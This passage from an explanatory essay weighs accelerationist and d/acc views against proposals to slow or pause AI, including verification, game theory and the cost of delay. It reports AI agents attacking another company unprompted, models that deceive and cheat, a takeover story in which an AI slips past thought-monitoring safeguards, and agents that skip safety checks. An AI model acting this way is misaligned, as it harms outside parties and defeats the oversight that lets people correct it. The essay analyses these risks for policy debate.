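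which is worse than 20%. Emulation would have to bring the later risk below about 11% to be worth it. Research on brains might also give AI companies new ideas long before anyone had emulated a person. Some supporters hope for the opposite benefit, that AI with a humanlike structure would be easier to align with human values.

Access would be unequal at first. Embryo selection would widen the gap between people slowly, because its gains are modest and take a generation to appear. Emulation could widen it almost immediately. A company with the first working emulation of a brilliant engineer could run 10,000 copies and might soon have a lead too large for anyone else to close. Enhanced researchers could still help everyone by publishing what they learned about safety, but the unenhanced majority would have no way to make them publish.

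### Who is the person, and who runs the hardware?

Philosophers disagree about whether an upload would be the same person. Chalmers thinks the most plausible way to survive uploading is to have the brain replaced piece by piece while staying awake. If a scan left the original brain intact, the person would still be there and the upload would seem to be someone else. Kurzweil holds that a person is a pattern that can continue in a new material, just as it already continues while the body replaces most of its matter.

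Copying minds would also create a practical problem for control, because authority belongs to particular people. If engineers copied an elected president, both versions would remember winning the election. They would start to differ within minutes, and courts or lawmakers would have to decide which of them could give orders, own the president's house and vote. If every copy could vote, whoever had the most computers could win elections by running more copies.

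Whoever runs the hardware could also pause an upload, delete its memories or change its values. Even without editing anything, the operator could back up an uploaded official, ask for approval of a plan, and restart from the backup with a new argument after each refusal. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 60 attempts would be about 95%. The copy that agreed would remember being asked only once and would believe it had decided freely.

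Encryption, independent inspectors and laws against unauthorised copying could make this harder. An upload that owned its computer would be safer still, though it would depend on whoever supplied the electricity, the building and the repairs. Biological people also depend on others for food and shelter, but nobody can yet reset them to an earlier state when they refuse to do something.

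## What do advocates of unconstrained acceleration assume?

Advocates of unconstrained acceleration assume either that competition will keep technology useful to people, or that the end of human control would be no great loss. Their views differ a good deal, but outsiders often treat them as one movement, partly because they praise one another. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen closes *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) with a list of "patron saints" that includes the philosopher Nick Land and the pseudonymous writers Beff Jezos and bayeslord, who helped to found effective accelerationism, or e/acc. The roboticist Hans Moravec and the AI researchers Marvin Minsky and Richard Sutton, who think machines may rightly take humanity's place, are often grouped with them.

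| Position | What drives progress | Existential risk | Human autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land | Capital, in a runaway feedback loop | Human survival is not what the process is for | People have little left and are running out of time |
| Effective accelerationism | Thermodynamics and competition | Holding technology back is the greater danger | People should be free to experiment, but future minds need not be human |
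| Andreessen | Markets and inventors | A bad idea that costs lives | Machines take over some choices, and wealth gives back more |
| Moravec, Minsky and Sutton | The growth of intelligence | Replacement by machines can be a success | Human control ends sooner or later |

### Land's runaway feedback

Land's *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism* (2017) contrasts two kinds of feedback. A thermostat uses negative feedback, because it turns the heating down when a room gets too warm. Capitalism, in Land's view, runs on positive feedback. Trade pays for industry and industry gives people more to trade, so each makes the other grow faster. Land holds that this loop has no purpose beyond its own growth and that mankind is "its temporary host, not its master".

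Land thinks people cannot steer acceleration because thinking takes time. As everything speeds up, governments have less time for each decision, and by the time the public starts to discuss acceleration, it is probably too late to act. He still recommends going further into the process as the only way out, borrowing a phrase from the French philosophers Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari, who wrote in 1972 of the need to "accelerate the process". He dismisses a left-wing version that Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams proposed in 2013, because he thinks anything able to keep speeding society up is capital.

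That definition makes part of the theory impossible to test, but the claim about steering is testable, and Andreessen supplies a counterexample. He complains that excessive caution stopped the spread of civilian nuclear power in the United States. President Nixon called in 1973 for 1,000 plants by 2000, but the country has never had many more than 100 working reactors. Wisely or not, a rich capitalist society held back a powerful technology for decades. Land could answer that AI develops much faster than nuclear engineering and rewards adopters almost immediately. This is a good reason to expect steering AI to be hard, but it doesn't show that people have already lost the ability.

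Land does not promise in his essay that people will survive the process or enjoy it, so he gives anyone who cares about either no reason to speed it up.

### From thermodynamics to a duty

Effective accelerationism tries to supply that reason. Jezos and bayeslord (2022) set out their case in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. Jezos is the physicist Guillaume Verdon, who founded the AI company Extropic, according to the podcast Bankless. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

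1. Physics favours arrangements of matter that capture more free energy (energy able to do work) and turn it into entropy.
2. Life, intelligence and capitalism are increasingly effective arrangements of this kind.
3. So the universe favours larger and smarter civilizations.
4. People should follow this "will of the universe".
5. Free competition finds new uses for energy better than central control does.
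6. So people should speed technology up and leave it largely free of central control.

Step 1 relies on the physicist Jeremy England's work on "dissipative adaptation", which builds on a theorem about small systems that exchange heat with their surroundings. If a system at temperature T releases heat Q as it follows a particular path, then

P(path) / P(same path in reverse) = e^(Q/kT),

where k is a constant that converts temperature into energy. If Q is ten times kT, the path is about 22,000 times as likely as its reverse. This explains why some changes are very hard to undo. It doesn't rank different futures by how much heat they release. When England compares two possible outcomes, the answer also depends on how easily the system can reach each of them. Petrol vapour and air would release a great deal of heat by burning, yet without a spark they can sit together for years. The theorem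 doesn't say how fast anything should happen either, so it is an odd foundation for a philosophy of speed.

The argument's measure is also a problem. The Sun releases energy roughly 20 trillion times as fast as human civilization uses it, but nobody concludes that the Sun matters more than humanity. Jezos and bayeslord avoid that conclusion by changing the measure partway through. Their physics is about turning free energy into entropy, but when they discuss the will of the universe, they say civilizations turn free energy into "utility". Utility depends on what somebody wants, which England's equations leave out.

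Step 4 moves from a claim about what nature tends to do to a claim about what people ought to do. A reader's comment under the notes imagines a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because the universe wills that the nutrients in her body return to the ecosystem. Even if the doctor's science is correct, it gives the woman's family no reason to agree. Appealing to inevitability doesn't justify the step either. If larger civilizations are certain to arrive, nobody needs a movement to hurry them along, and if they aren't certain, people need some other reason to want them.

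The argument would be stronger if its defenders stopped appealing to the universe and said openly that more intelligence and consciousness would be good, and that physics and economics only help people find out how to get there. That view is coherent, but it is a poor argument for haste. Bostrom calculated in *Astronomical Waste* (2003) that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years to someone who wants to maximise the number of good lives across the cosmos. People who hope that consciousness will spread to the stars therefore have an unusually strong reason to avoid a mistake that ends it on Earth.

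Advocates would also need to know that the minds that spread are conscious. Jezos and bayeslord say there is no need to worry about "zombie" intelligence, which would be clever but feel nothing, because conscious minds would outcompete it. *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists* calls this passage a central point of dispute. The notes offer no evidence for this claim. If it is wrong, free competition could fill the galaxy with machines for which nothing is good or bad.

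### How many deaths does delay cause?

Andreessen argues for faster AI development as a way to save people alive today. He expects AI to prevent deaths from causes including car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire in war. He concludes that slowing AI down will let people die, which he calls "a form of murder".

The cost could be very large. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would prevent one death in ten, each year of delay would cost six million lives. But the same arithmetic applies to risk. The world has about 8.2 billion people, so a year's delay would save more lives than it cost if it lowered the chance of human extinction by more than

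6 million / 8.2 billion ≈ 0.07 percentage points.

If AI prevented every death, the figure would be about 0.7 points. Neither calculation counts future generations. Delay might not lower the risk at all, in which case the deaths it caused would bring no benefit. The argument therefore depends on how large the danger is and whether extra time would reduce it, and Andreessen doesn't discuss either. He lists "existential risk" among the names of a "demoralization campaign" against technology, along with "sustainability" and "tech ethics". His argument also assumes that all AI speeds up or slows down together, but a government could restrict the training of the most powerful general models and still approve a cancer-screening program quickly.

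Andreessen writes that people "will always be the masters of technology". He accepts that machines take some choices away from people, but argues that the wealth machines create gives people far more freedom to shape their lives. He rejects a universal basic income, which he thinks would turn people into "zoo animals to be farmed by the state", so they would have to earn this wealth. His account of freedom therefore depends on well-paid work being available.

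Andreessen argues from comparative advantage that free markets guarantee high employment at any level of technology. A lawyer who types faster than any assistant still hires one, because typing takes time away from practising law. But unlike the lawyer, an AI can be copied, so a company could run another copy to do the assistant's work. As with Hanson's ems, the assistant's wage would then fall to about the cost of running a copy. Comparative advantage would protect that wage only while computing power was too scarce to run the extra copy. Otherwise, it would still ensure that people could find something to sell, but they might not earn enough to live on.

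### Does competition protect people?

Andreessen and the e/acc writers trust competition more than they trust regulators. Buyers and local managers know things that a distant planner doesn't, and a company that ignores its customers loses them. Jezos and bayeslord also cite the biologist Ronald Fisher's theorem that a population's average fitness rises faster when its members vary more in fitness. They infer that society learns fastest when many people can try different things. This argument is strong for restaurants, phones and most software.

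Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, said on September 15, 2026, that AI needed no new laws or regulations (Stanciuc, 2026, *"We don't need any new laws," Jensen Huang tells Dreamforce*). He was speaking at Dreamforce, a conference held by the software company Salesforce, where Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued for a slowdown earlier in the same keynote. Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026) quotes The Guardian's report, in which Huang urged companies to "run as fast as you can" and to hold back products until they know the products are safe. According to Jeong (2026), a reporter for the South Korean site iNews24, Huang reasoned that safety comes first but is an engineering problem that companies can manage with enough testing, so they don't have to trade it against speed.

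In August, Huang advised laboratories to pace themselves if they felt out of control (Dina, 2026, *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*). But by mid-September he was putting the risk that AI would end the world by 2030 at zero. Even if he is right, his estimate leaves out most of the period people worry about.

Nvidia sells the chips that AI companies need, so Huang has an obvious interest in speed. Slashdot also reports investor Michael Burry's view that the AI companies' warnings are self-serving and work as hype before they sell shares. Either side's motives don't show who is right, and Huang has a point that companies suffer when their products fail, since a customer whose AI agent deletes the accounts will switch to a competitor.

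Markets are much worse at punishing harm to people who aren't customers. That September, Altman described one such case, in which OpenAI's agents hacked into another company, as a "wake-up call". The victim of such an attack may not be a customer with business to take elsewhere. Huang's rule about holding back products also doesn't cover AI that a company uses only internally.

Bankruptcy also limits market discipline. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion can earn $50 billion by releasing a system that has a 1% chance of doing $100 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $1 trillion, but the company can't lose more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is at most $10 billion and the release looks profitable. Andreessen takes the economist William Nordhaus's finding that innovators keep only about 2% of the value they create as proof that innovation is philanthropic, but most of the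 harm can also fall on other people.

Fisher's theorem depends on selection removing failures while the rest of the population carries on. When a restaurant closes, for example, other cooks learn from it. An irreversible global disaster caused by an AI company would leave nobody to apply the lesson. If ten companies each run an independent 1% risk of such a disaster per year, the chance of at least one within a decade is about 63%.

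Competition may also select for the wrong traits. Hendrycks argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that evolution happens wherever things vary, pass on their traits and spread at different rates, and that AI agents meet all three conditions. In an invented example, 1% of the agents in use skip a safety check that slows the others down. If their number grows 20% faster each month than the number of careful agents, they make up half of the total after about 25 months and 88% after three years. This can happen even if no company wants dangerous AI, as long as each buyer prefers the faster agent.

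Critics can fairly reply that developers choose which AI systems to build and copy, so the process resembles dog breeding more than evolution in the wild. Breeders turned wolves into tame dogs because owners wanted tameness, and companies will likewise keep a safeguard if their customers value it. Where a safeguard mainly protects people who aren't customers, someone has to change the financial incentives, for example by making developers liable for damage. Hendrycks himself thinks institutions could do this, which means that competition protects people best when it has some constraints.

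Competition also protects people less once companies no longer need them as workers and customers.

### Machines as heirs

Moravec, Minsky and Sutton do not see the loss of human control as necessarily a failure. Moravec's *Mind Children* (1988) describes intelligent machines as humanity's offspring, who will work for people for a time and then go their own way, while people fade out like aged parents. Minsky asked in a 1994 *Scientific American* article whether robots would inherit the Earth and answered, "Yes, but they will be our children."

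Sutton, a winner of the Turing Award, gave the most explicit argument in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel:

1. No government or organisation speaks for humanity as a whole, and people don't agree on how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at the human level.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

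Richard Sutton argues that AI or technologically augmented people will inevitably succeed humanity as it is now. His argument has four premises: humanity has no unified view of how the world should be run, researchers will figure out how intelligence works, they will go on to reach superintelligence, and the most intelligent beings will eventually gain resources and power. The first premise explains why nobody will prevent the succession. The fourth is the weakest, since the most intelligent people seldom run governments, though humanity's dominance over other animals gives it some support.

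That conclusion is a forecast, and Sutton has separate reasons for welcoming the outcome. He regards designed intelligence as one of the great stages in the history of the universe, after stars, planets and life. He also says that humanity's record is poor and that most people have little influence over their governments anyway. In the abstract of his talk *The future of AI*, he opposes "centralized control based on fear", whether of people or of AI, and prefers decentralised cooperation.

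Patel accepted all four premises and still objected. The Industrial Revolution and the Bolshevik Revolution were both changes, he said, and someone living under the tsar would have wanted to know which one was coming. Calling the successors part of humanity doesn't guarantee a good outcome either, because the Nazis were human. Patel suggested treating AI as good parents treat children, by giving it sound values without planning its life. Sutton doubted that there are values everyone could agree on, but he agreed that change should be voluntary.

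The fourth premise applies whether or not people consent, so an inevitable succession may not be voluntary. If Sutton is serious that it must be voluntary, most people would have to agree to the handover and be able to refuse it. That would require the kind of control that he says humanity lacks.

Whether succession counts as an existential catastrophe depends on the successors. Bostrom's definition doesn't require the survivors to be *Homo sapiens*, so a gradual, peaceful handover to conscious machines with rich lives might not qualify, but violent replacement by machines that feel nothing would. Human autonomy ends in both cases, at least at the level of civilization. Succession by AI also differs in timing from succession by children. Parents normally keep their homes and rights while their children grow up, whereas AI might overtake everyone alive within a few years.

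### Buterin's alternative

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, shares Andreessen's enthusiasm for technology but thinks its direction matters as much as its speed. In *My techno-optimism* (2023) he proposed "d/acc", where the d can stand for defensive, decentralised, democratic or differential. The idea is to speed up technologies that make defence easier than attack, and to do so before more dangerous ones arrive.

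Buterin's historical model is Switzerland, whose mountains made it hard to conquer and helped its people govern themselves locally. Technology could create similar conditions elsewhere. Vaccines and better indoor air filters would make a pandemic less deadly, local power supplies would make a country harder to paralyse, and secure software would make it harder to hack. Tools that help readers judge disputed claims would protect public debate.

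This plan addresses both existential risk and autonomy. A singleton might stop every dangerous project, but people would then depend on its goodwill. If many people could protect themselves, fewer threats would require a powerful authority. The order of inventions can matter a great deal. Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, gives the example of a missile shield, whose effect depends on whether it comes before or after many countries have long-range missiles.

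Under d/acc, somebody still has to choose what to speed up. Markets undersupply many defences, because someone who pays for clean air in a railway station protects thousands of strangers who pay nothing. Governments and donors would have to fund such work. D/acc therefore relies on deliberate steering much more than e/acc does, though it can spread the decisions among many funders.

### Can anyone tell defence from offence?

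An air filter is clearly defensive, since it is nearly useless for starting a pandemic. AI that finds flaws in software is harder to classify, because working out how a flaw could be exploited helps both defenders who want to fix it and attackers who want to break in.

Whether attackers or defenders gain more depends on the steps that follow. Suppose a flawed program runs on a million computers and, once a repair is published, half of the unrepaired machines receive it each week. Publishing the repair also reveals the flaw, because attackers can compare the old code with the new. If they need two weeks to write an attack, 250,000 machines are still vulnerable, but if AI cuts that to one day, about 906,000 are. Faster AI helps defenders write the repair, but it doesn't make hospitals and factories install it sooner.

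Defenders might have the advantage in the longer run, because they can find and remove flaws in their own code before releasing it. The dangerous period comes before then, when AI is good at finding flaws but the world still runs on old software. Anthropic's Project Glasswing fits this description, since it found serious flaws faster than people could repair them.

Anthropic gave defenders a head start by keeping Mythos Preview from the public, but this was hardly decentralised, since one company decided who could use the model. Publishing it would have spread power more widely and also given attackers access to it. Buterin's goals of defence and decentralisation can therefore conflict, and the conflict is likely to be sharpest for the most capable systems.

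General-purpose AI is the hardest case, because the same model can design a vaccine or a virus. Nielsen quotes von Neumann's 1955 warning that helpful and dangerous techniques are so entangled that nobody can "separate the lions from the lambs". Nielsen adds that the power an AI confers matters most, whether or not the AI stays obedient, because one that perfectly obeyed a doomsday cult would still be a disaster.

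D/acc also depends on the assumption that a defence exists. Nielsen uses the term "recipes for ruin" for simple, cheap instructions that would let a small group do catastrophic damage. Some would be harmless in a well-prepared world, as a germ is to people with immunity, but others might defeat any defence. Buterin conceded in a 2025 follow-up that defensive technology might not be ready before very powerful AI arrives, and considered ways to slow AI down in an emergency. If no defence against a recipe is possible, building defences first would not help, and people would have to prevent the recipe's discovery.

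## Could the world slow or stop the transition until it is safe?

The world could probably slow the transition for a while, because the most advanced AI comes from a few companies that all need huge numbers of scarce chips. Stopping it for years would be much harder. The United States and China would both have to stop, and each would need good evidence that the other wasn't continuing in secret.

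Plans to slow or stop the transition assume that people can control the pace of AI development even if they couldn't control a superintelligence. Controlling the pace is easier in one way, because inspectors would deal with companies, chips and power supplies rather than a machine that could outwit them. But they have to succeed before anyone builds such a machine. A delay also doesn't settle what people should do with the extra time or who should be in control afterwards.

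### Four ways to hold AI back

| Measure | What developers must stop | What they may still do | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowdown | Improving AI faster than safety work can follow | Build stronger models at a slower pace | No fixed end |
| Conditional pause | Training more capable frontier models | Sell existing models and do safety research | When an agreed condition holds |
| Ban on self-improving AI | Letting AI build its own successors | Improve AI under human direction | If lawmakers lift it |
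| Ban on superintelligence | Building any system above a set level of ability | Build weaker or narrower AI | If lawmakers lift it |

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, want the strictest of these. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that a superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would kill everyone, no matter who built it. According to Conitzer's *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), the AI in their takeover story comes to think so differently from humans that safeguards designed to catch dangerous thoughts miss them. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore call for a treaty to halt the work everywhere. They suggest that nobody own more than eight of the best AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring.

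In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, proposes that people refuse to build AI that combines high intelligence, generality and autonomy, and instead build powerful tools that lack at least one of the three. He would enforce this partly by capping the training of any model at 10²⁷ operations.

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a bill before the US Congress from Sanders and Casar, would permanently outlaw superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator has clear rules in place. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty". Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reported that staff at several AI companies supported the bill but that it was unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled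 Congress. Reason reported in November that Casar wanted the next Congress to prioritize a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement.

AI companies have mostly asked for less. In June 2026, Anthropic said it expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. The next month, 1,171 employees of frontier companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It asks the US government to support international work on the tools needed to slow automated AI development, but doesn't yet call for a slowdown.

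Anthropic's chief executive went further on September 12. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that companies must improve their models more slowly, for two reasons. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. Second, in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face without anyone telling them to. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm that was as badly aligned could take over the entire internet.

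Amodei saw little point in earlier calls for a pause, because researchers could learn little about dangerous AI from the weak models of 2023. Today's models do deceive and cheat, so he thinks an extra year or two of studying them could greatly reduce the risk. Under his plan, companies would first give outside evaluators the same access as employees. Companies in democratic countries would next agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of development, and democratic governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

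His main rivals agreed within nine hours. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that Musk wrote "Dario is right" and that Altman agreed on the need to "pace the frontier". Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, thought the direction was right but said the details needed working through. ABC News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to slow down for safety* (2026) reports that Altman also promised to let in outside evaluators. Berkowitz pointed out that the companies still had to agree on what "slow" meant.

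By November, Amodei wanted the law to set a speed limit on self-improvement, though he called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable" (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026). Anthropic therefore seems to have risked little in June when it offered to pause, since its chief executive thinks nobody can meet the condition it set.

### A speed limit on self-improvement

The speed limit is a waiting period between finishing a new frontier model and using it to improve the next one. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic has adopted only 14. Staff can still use the model for safety and security work during the wait, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*.

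Requiring each new model to wait 14 days before it helps build its successor makes little difference while models appear months apart, but it would matter much more in an intelligence explosion. It would limit development to 26 generations a year, however fast research became. A 60-day wait would limit it to six, and a 90-day wait to four. Any such wait guarantees a minimum time between generations, which in Ord's analysis keeps progress from becoming infinite in a finite period.

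A waiting period doesn't limit how much each generation of models improves on the last, and the previous model can keep working while the new one is held back. Amodei's proposed law would apply the wait only to models significantly more capable than earlier ones, so a developer might divide one large improvement into several small ones to avoid it.

### What would a working pause need?

Anthropic says a credible pause has to specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates. Developers must also be able to detect hidden training runs and verify that the others have stopped.

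**The trigger** has to be something people can measure. Computing power is the easiest to measure, but a fixed cap becomes looser as software improves. If training became three times as efficient each year, after three years a developer could stay under Aguirre's cap and build a model that would take 27 times as much computing power today. A limit on ability avoids this problem but is harder to define. Sanders and Casar count as superintelligence any system that can match people across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. A court might decide that current models already qualify.

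Recursive self-improvement is no easier to define. Conitzer asks whether it has begun when AI does some of the steps, or when AI does everything and people only approve its proposals. A rule requiring human approval might achieve little because people could defer to the AI, as judges already tend to defer to simple programs that label a defendant "high-risk".

**Detecting a hidden training run** is harder than finding a missile silo, as Anthropic concedes. A hundred thousand chips that draw a kilowatt each use 100 megawatts, so satellite images or electricity records could probably reveal a very large data centre. But neither would easily show whether the chips were running a model for customers or training a forbidden one. Research into better algorithms needs fewer chips and would be even harder to detect.

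**Verification** would therefore have to happen inside the data centres. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) describes "Plan A", a proposal from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. In it, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race, pause in 2035, when AI matches top human experts, and restart in 2040. Both countries declare their computing power, inspectors count the chips, and developers may train models only in audited data centres.

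Gan's model shows why such a pause might not last. In the example, one country is six months behind the other. If the leader stopped and the follower didn't, the follower would catch up in 12 months. Catching up would take more than six months because the follower at first gets 81% of its progress from the leader's ideas, and it has fewer left to borrow as the gap closes.

Those 12 months are also the time the leader has to discover cheating and respond. Gan assumes that computing power keeps doubling every six months during the pause, so this time shrinks. After two years, a cheating follower would need only 5.7 months to catch up. The shorter this time is, the more monitoring the agreement needs. In the example, after 18.9 months, monitoring costs more than the pause is worth to the two countries. If monitoring were twice as expensive, they would have no reason to start. If it were half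 as expensive, they could continue for 31.8 months, but Plan A's pause would have to last 60 months.

Gan presents the numbers as illustrations, so the direction matters more than the dates. Freezing the number of chips would presumably make the agreement last longer, but it would also restrict the AI services people already use.

**An adjudicator** has to decide whether someone has broken the agreement. Parekh writes that under the legislation Amodei proposes, government testers or licensed companies could block a model's training as well as its release. Companies that tried to judge one another might break competition law. A contributor to Lawfare argues that this uncertainty already discourages AI companies from working together on safety, and Amodei wants the US government to consider waivers. Neither superpower would have to obey an international court, so each government would judge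 the evidence itself and resume training if it believed the other had cheated.

**The condition for ending the pause** may be the hardest part to write. In October 2026, Conitzer joined a working group at an event held by FAR.AI, an AI safety nonprofit, that tried to list the conditions under which recursive self-improvement would make sense. One person declined to take part because he couldn't imagine a reasonable list. The others filled a spreadsheet with conditions ranging from fixing vulnerable software to making sure AI wouldn't take over most of the universe with space probes.

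Conitzer thinks they disagreed because they imagined different outcomes. Some pictured a stronger version of today's AI that stays inside computers, and others pictured an AI that runs factories and robots. The most extreme possibility is an AI whose view of the world no person could understand. Better cybersecurity would help a lot against the first kind of AI and very little against the last. Conitzer also thinks people can't simply leave the problem to AI, because building the AI that takes over alignment research would be the last alignment work people did themselves.

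The Sanders–Casar pause has a much simpler condition for ending, which is that the regulator is running and has its rules in place. This is easy to check, but a regulator could have clear rules long before anyone knew how to align a superintelligence.

### How AI differs from missiles

Anthropic cites the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 as evidence that rivals can verify an agreement about complex technology. The treaty banned a whole class of American and Soviet missiles. Inspectors watched both sides destroy them and kept watch outside a missile factory in each country for years. The United States withdrew in 2019 after accusing Russia of building a banned missile. The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, had no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a very large weapons programme after joining.

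An AI pause has some advantages over these treaties. Gan notes that cooperation is easier when the parties are few and share a large stake, and a pause between two leading powers would meet both conditions. But cheating could matter more under a pause, because a hidden training run might give a country a decisive lead, while a hidden missile adds little to an arsenal of thousands. Inspectors would also have to look inside data centres that hold commercial and military secrets. Gan cites the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can endanger a country. Gan's model leaves that danger out, so a real agreement might be harder to sustain than one in the model.

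The Montreal Protocol, another of Gan's precedents, phased out the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and nearly every country joined. Manufacturers could replace those chemicals with others that worked almost as well. Aguirre's powerful tools would be the nearest substitute for superintelligence, but they wouldn't replace the military advantage of having it first.

### Starting out of fear

Conitzer, who works on game theory, analysed how two companies or countries might decide whether to start recursive self-improvement. A party that starts gains 1 but causes expected damage of r to each party. If both start and the damage adds up, each suffers 2r. The table shows the results for r = 0.75, with party A's result first.

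| | B starts | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| **A starts** | −0.5, −0.5 | 0.25, −0.75 |
| **A waits** | −0.75, 0.25 | 0, 0 |

A ends up 0.25 better off by starting, whatever B does. B is in the same position, so both start and each loses 0.5, although both would have been better off if neither had started. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and in this game it arises only if r is between 0.5 and 1. Below 0.5, both parties gain even if both start. Above 1, starting hurts whoever does it, so each party waits even without an agreement.

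The damage might not add up, however. Perhaps self-improving AI would either end civilization or be harmless, regardless of who started it or how many did. A second start would then add no risk. With r = 1.5, the results are:

| | B starts | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| **A starts** | −0.5, −0.5 | −0.5, −1.5 |
| **A waits** | −1.5, −0.5 | 0, 0 |

Waiting is now stable, because a party that starts while the other waits lowers its result from 0 to −0.5. But starting is also stable, because if B is going to start anyway, A can't avoid the danger and might as well have the benefits. Conitzer compares the parties to two neighbours in a house that may be extremely flammable. Neither would light candles if they lived there alone, but each does because the other will. According to ABC News, Joe Benton, a former member of a safety team at Anthropic, described a similar fear among safety researchers that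 less conscientious people would replace them if their companies stopped.

The second table also shows how much trust the parties need. Suppose A thinks B will start with probability p. On average, A loses 1.5p by waiting and 0.5 by starting, so it should wait only if p is below one-third. If r were 10, A should wait unless it was more than 90% sure that B would start. Inspectors therefore have to make a secret start unlikely enough that waiting is the better choice, but they don't have to prove that a rival has stopped. The more dangerous both sides think the technology is, the less certainty they need.

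Conitzer's payoffs include no extra penalty for being left behind. If a party that waited while its rival started lost a further 1 because the rival could dominate it, the threshold at r = 1.5 would fall from one-third to one-fifth. Even perfect inspections wouldn't help if the parties disagreed about the danger. If A thinks r is 0.75 and B thinks it is 1.5, A starts regardless of what B does, and B starts too because it expects A to.

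### What a year's delay costs

Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Any delay to AI that could cure diseases would lead to more deaths like his, so people who want a delay have to show that it would prevent something worse.

The calculation used to test Andreessen's argument also gives the break-even point for a delay. About 0.8% of the world's population dies each year. If advanced AI would prevent every death as soon as it arrived, a one-year delay would break even for people now alive if it lowered the chance of extinction by about 0.8 percentage points.

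The assumption that AI would prevent every death is extreme, especially for the first year. If AI prevented a quarter of them, the break-even point would fall to 0.2 points. It would be lower still if the delay applied only to the most dangerous systems and researchers could keep using weaker AI to develop medicines.

Counting future generations lowers the 0.8-point figure further. If extinction would also prevent nine future lives for every person alive today, the figure falls to 0.08 points. Bostrom's willingness to accept millions of years of delay comes from applying the same reasoning to all the lives that could fill the cosmos. People who think nobody is harmed by never being born will prefer the original figure.

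The sum can also help estimate when a delay should end. In a hypothetical example, the chance of extinction is 20%, and each year of safety work removes a quarter of the remaining risk. The first year of delay lowers the risk by 5 points, the seventh by about 0.9 and the eighth by about 0.7. The delay should end after seven years if AI would prevent every death, and after twelve if it would prevent a quarter of them. The example leaves out other dangers that AI might help with, such as pandemics, and the possibility that a temporary ban becomes permanent.

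People disagree far more about d than about the arithmetic. Gan borrows a scenario from the AI Futures Project in which independent assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it. The chance of catastrophe, which includes losing control of AI as well as extinction, falls from 75% to about 40%. For the model, Gan assumes that a 12-month pause would have the same effect. Somebody who puts the risk near zero, as Huang does until 2030, would see almost no benefit in waiting. If a slowdown let a more reckless developer take the lead, d would be negative, and the delay would increase expected deaths through both the wait itself and the higher risk of catastrophe.

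### Would rivals catch up?

David Sacks, a technology investor and former Trump official, argues that slowing down simply lets adversaries catch up. Amodei partly agrees. He writes that democracies can slow down only by as much as American companies lead China's. Parekh reports that Amodei puts this lead at rarely more than 6 to 12 months. In Gan's example, a leader six months ahead could stop alone for a year before its rival drew level. That is long enough for a 90-day wait, but probably not for solving alignment.

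Gan also finds that, in the model, some safety rules lower the leading country's own chance of causing a catastrophe but raise the global chance if the other country keeps racing. These rules slow the leader late in the process, when AI is already very capable, which lets a less safe rival catch up.

Export controls could extend the American lead by making it harder for China to obtain chips. Amodei wants to combine them with talks, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that the lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. The two policies may conflict, because a government that can't buy the best chips has reason to suspect that a pause is meant to keep it behind. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* reported in September that China was calling the proposed slowdown a "Cold War tactic". Talks have begun on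 a smaller scale, and Amodei welcomes White House steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Without an agreement, a government that wanted to slow its rival would have to rely on export controls or sabotage.

### Who would gain from a slowdown?

A pause gives power to whoever enforces it. An agency that can inspect every large data centre could favour some companies or exempt its own government's military projects. A permanent ban would need permanent inspection, and as software became more efficient, inspectors would have to monitor ever smaller collections of chips. Monitoring anyone with nine chips would already be quite intrusive. Supporters of a pause can reply that an agency that counts chips has much less power than a company or state that controls a superintelligence, and that courts and legislatures can still overrule the agency. This reply works best for a pause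 that has an end date and applies equally to governments and companies.

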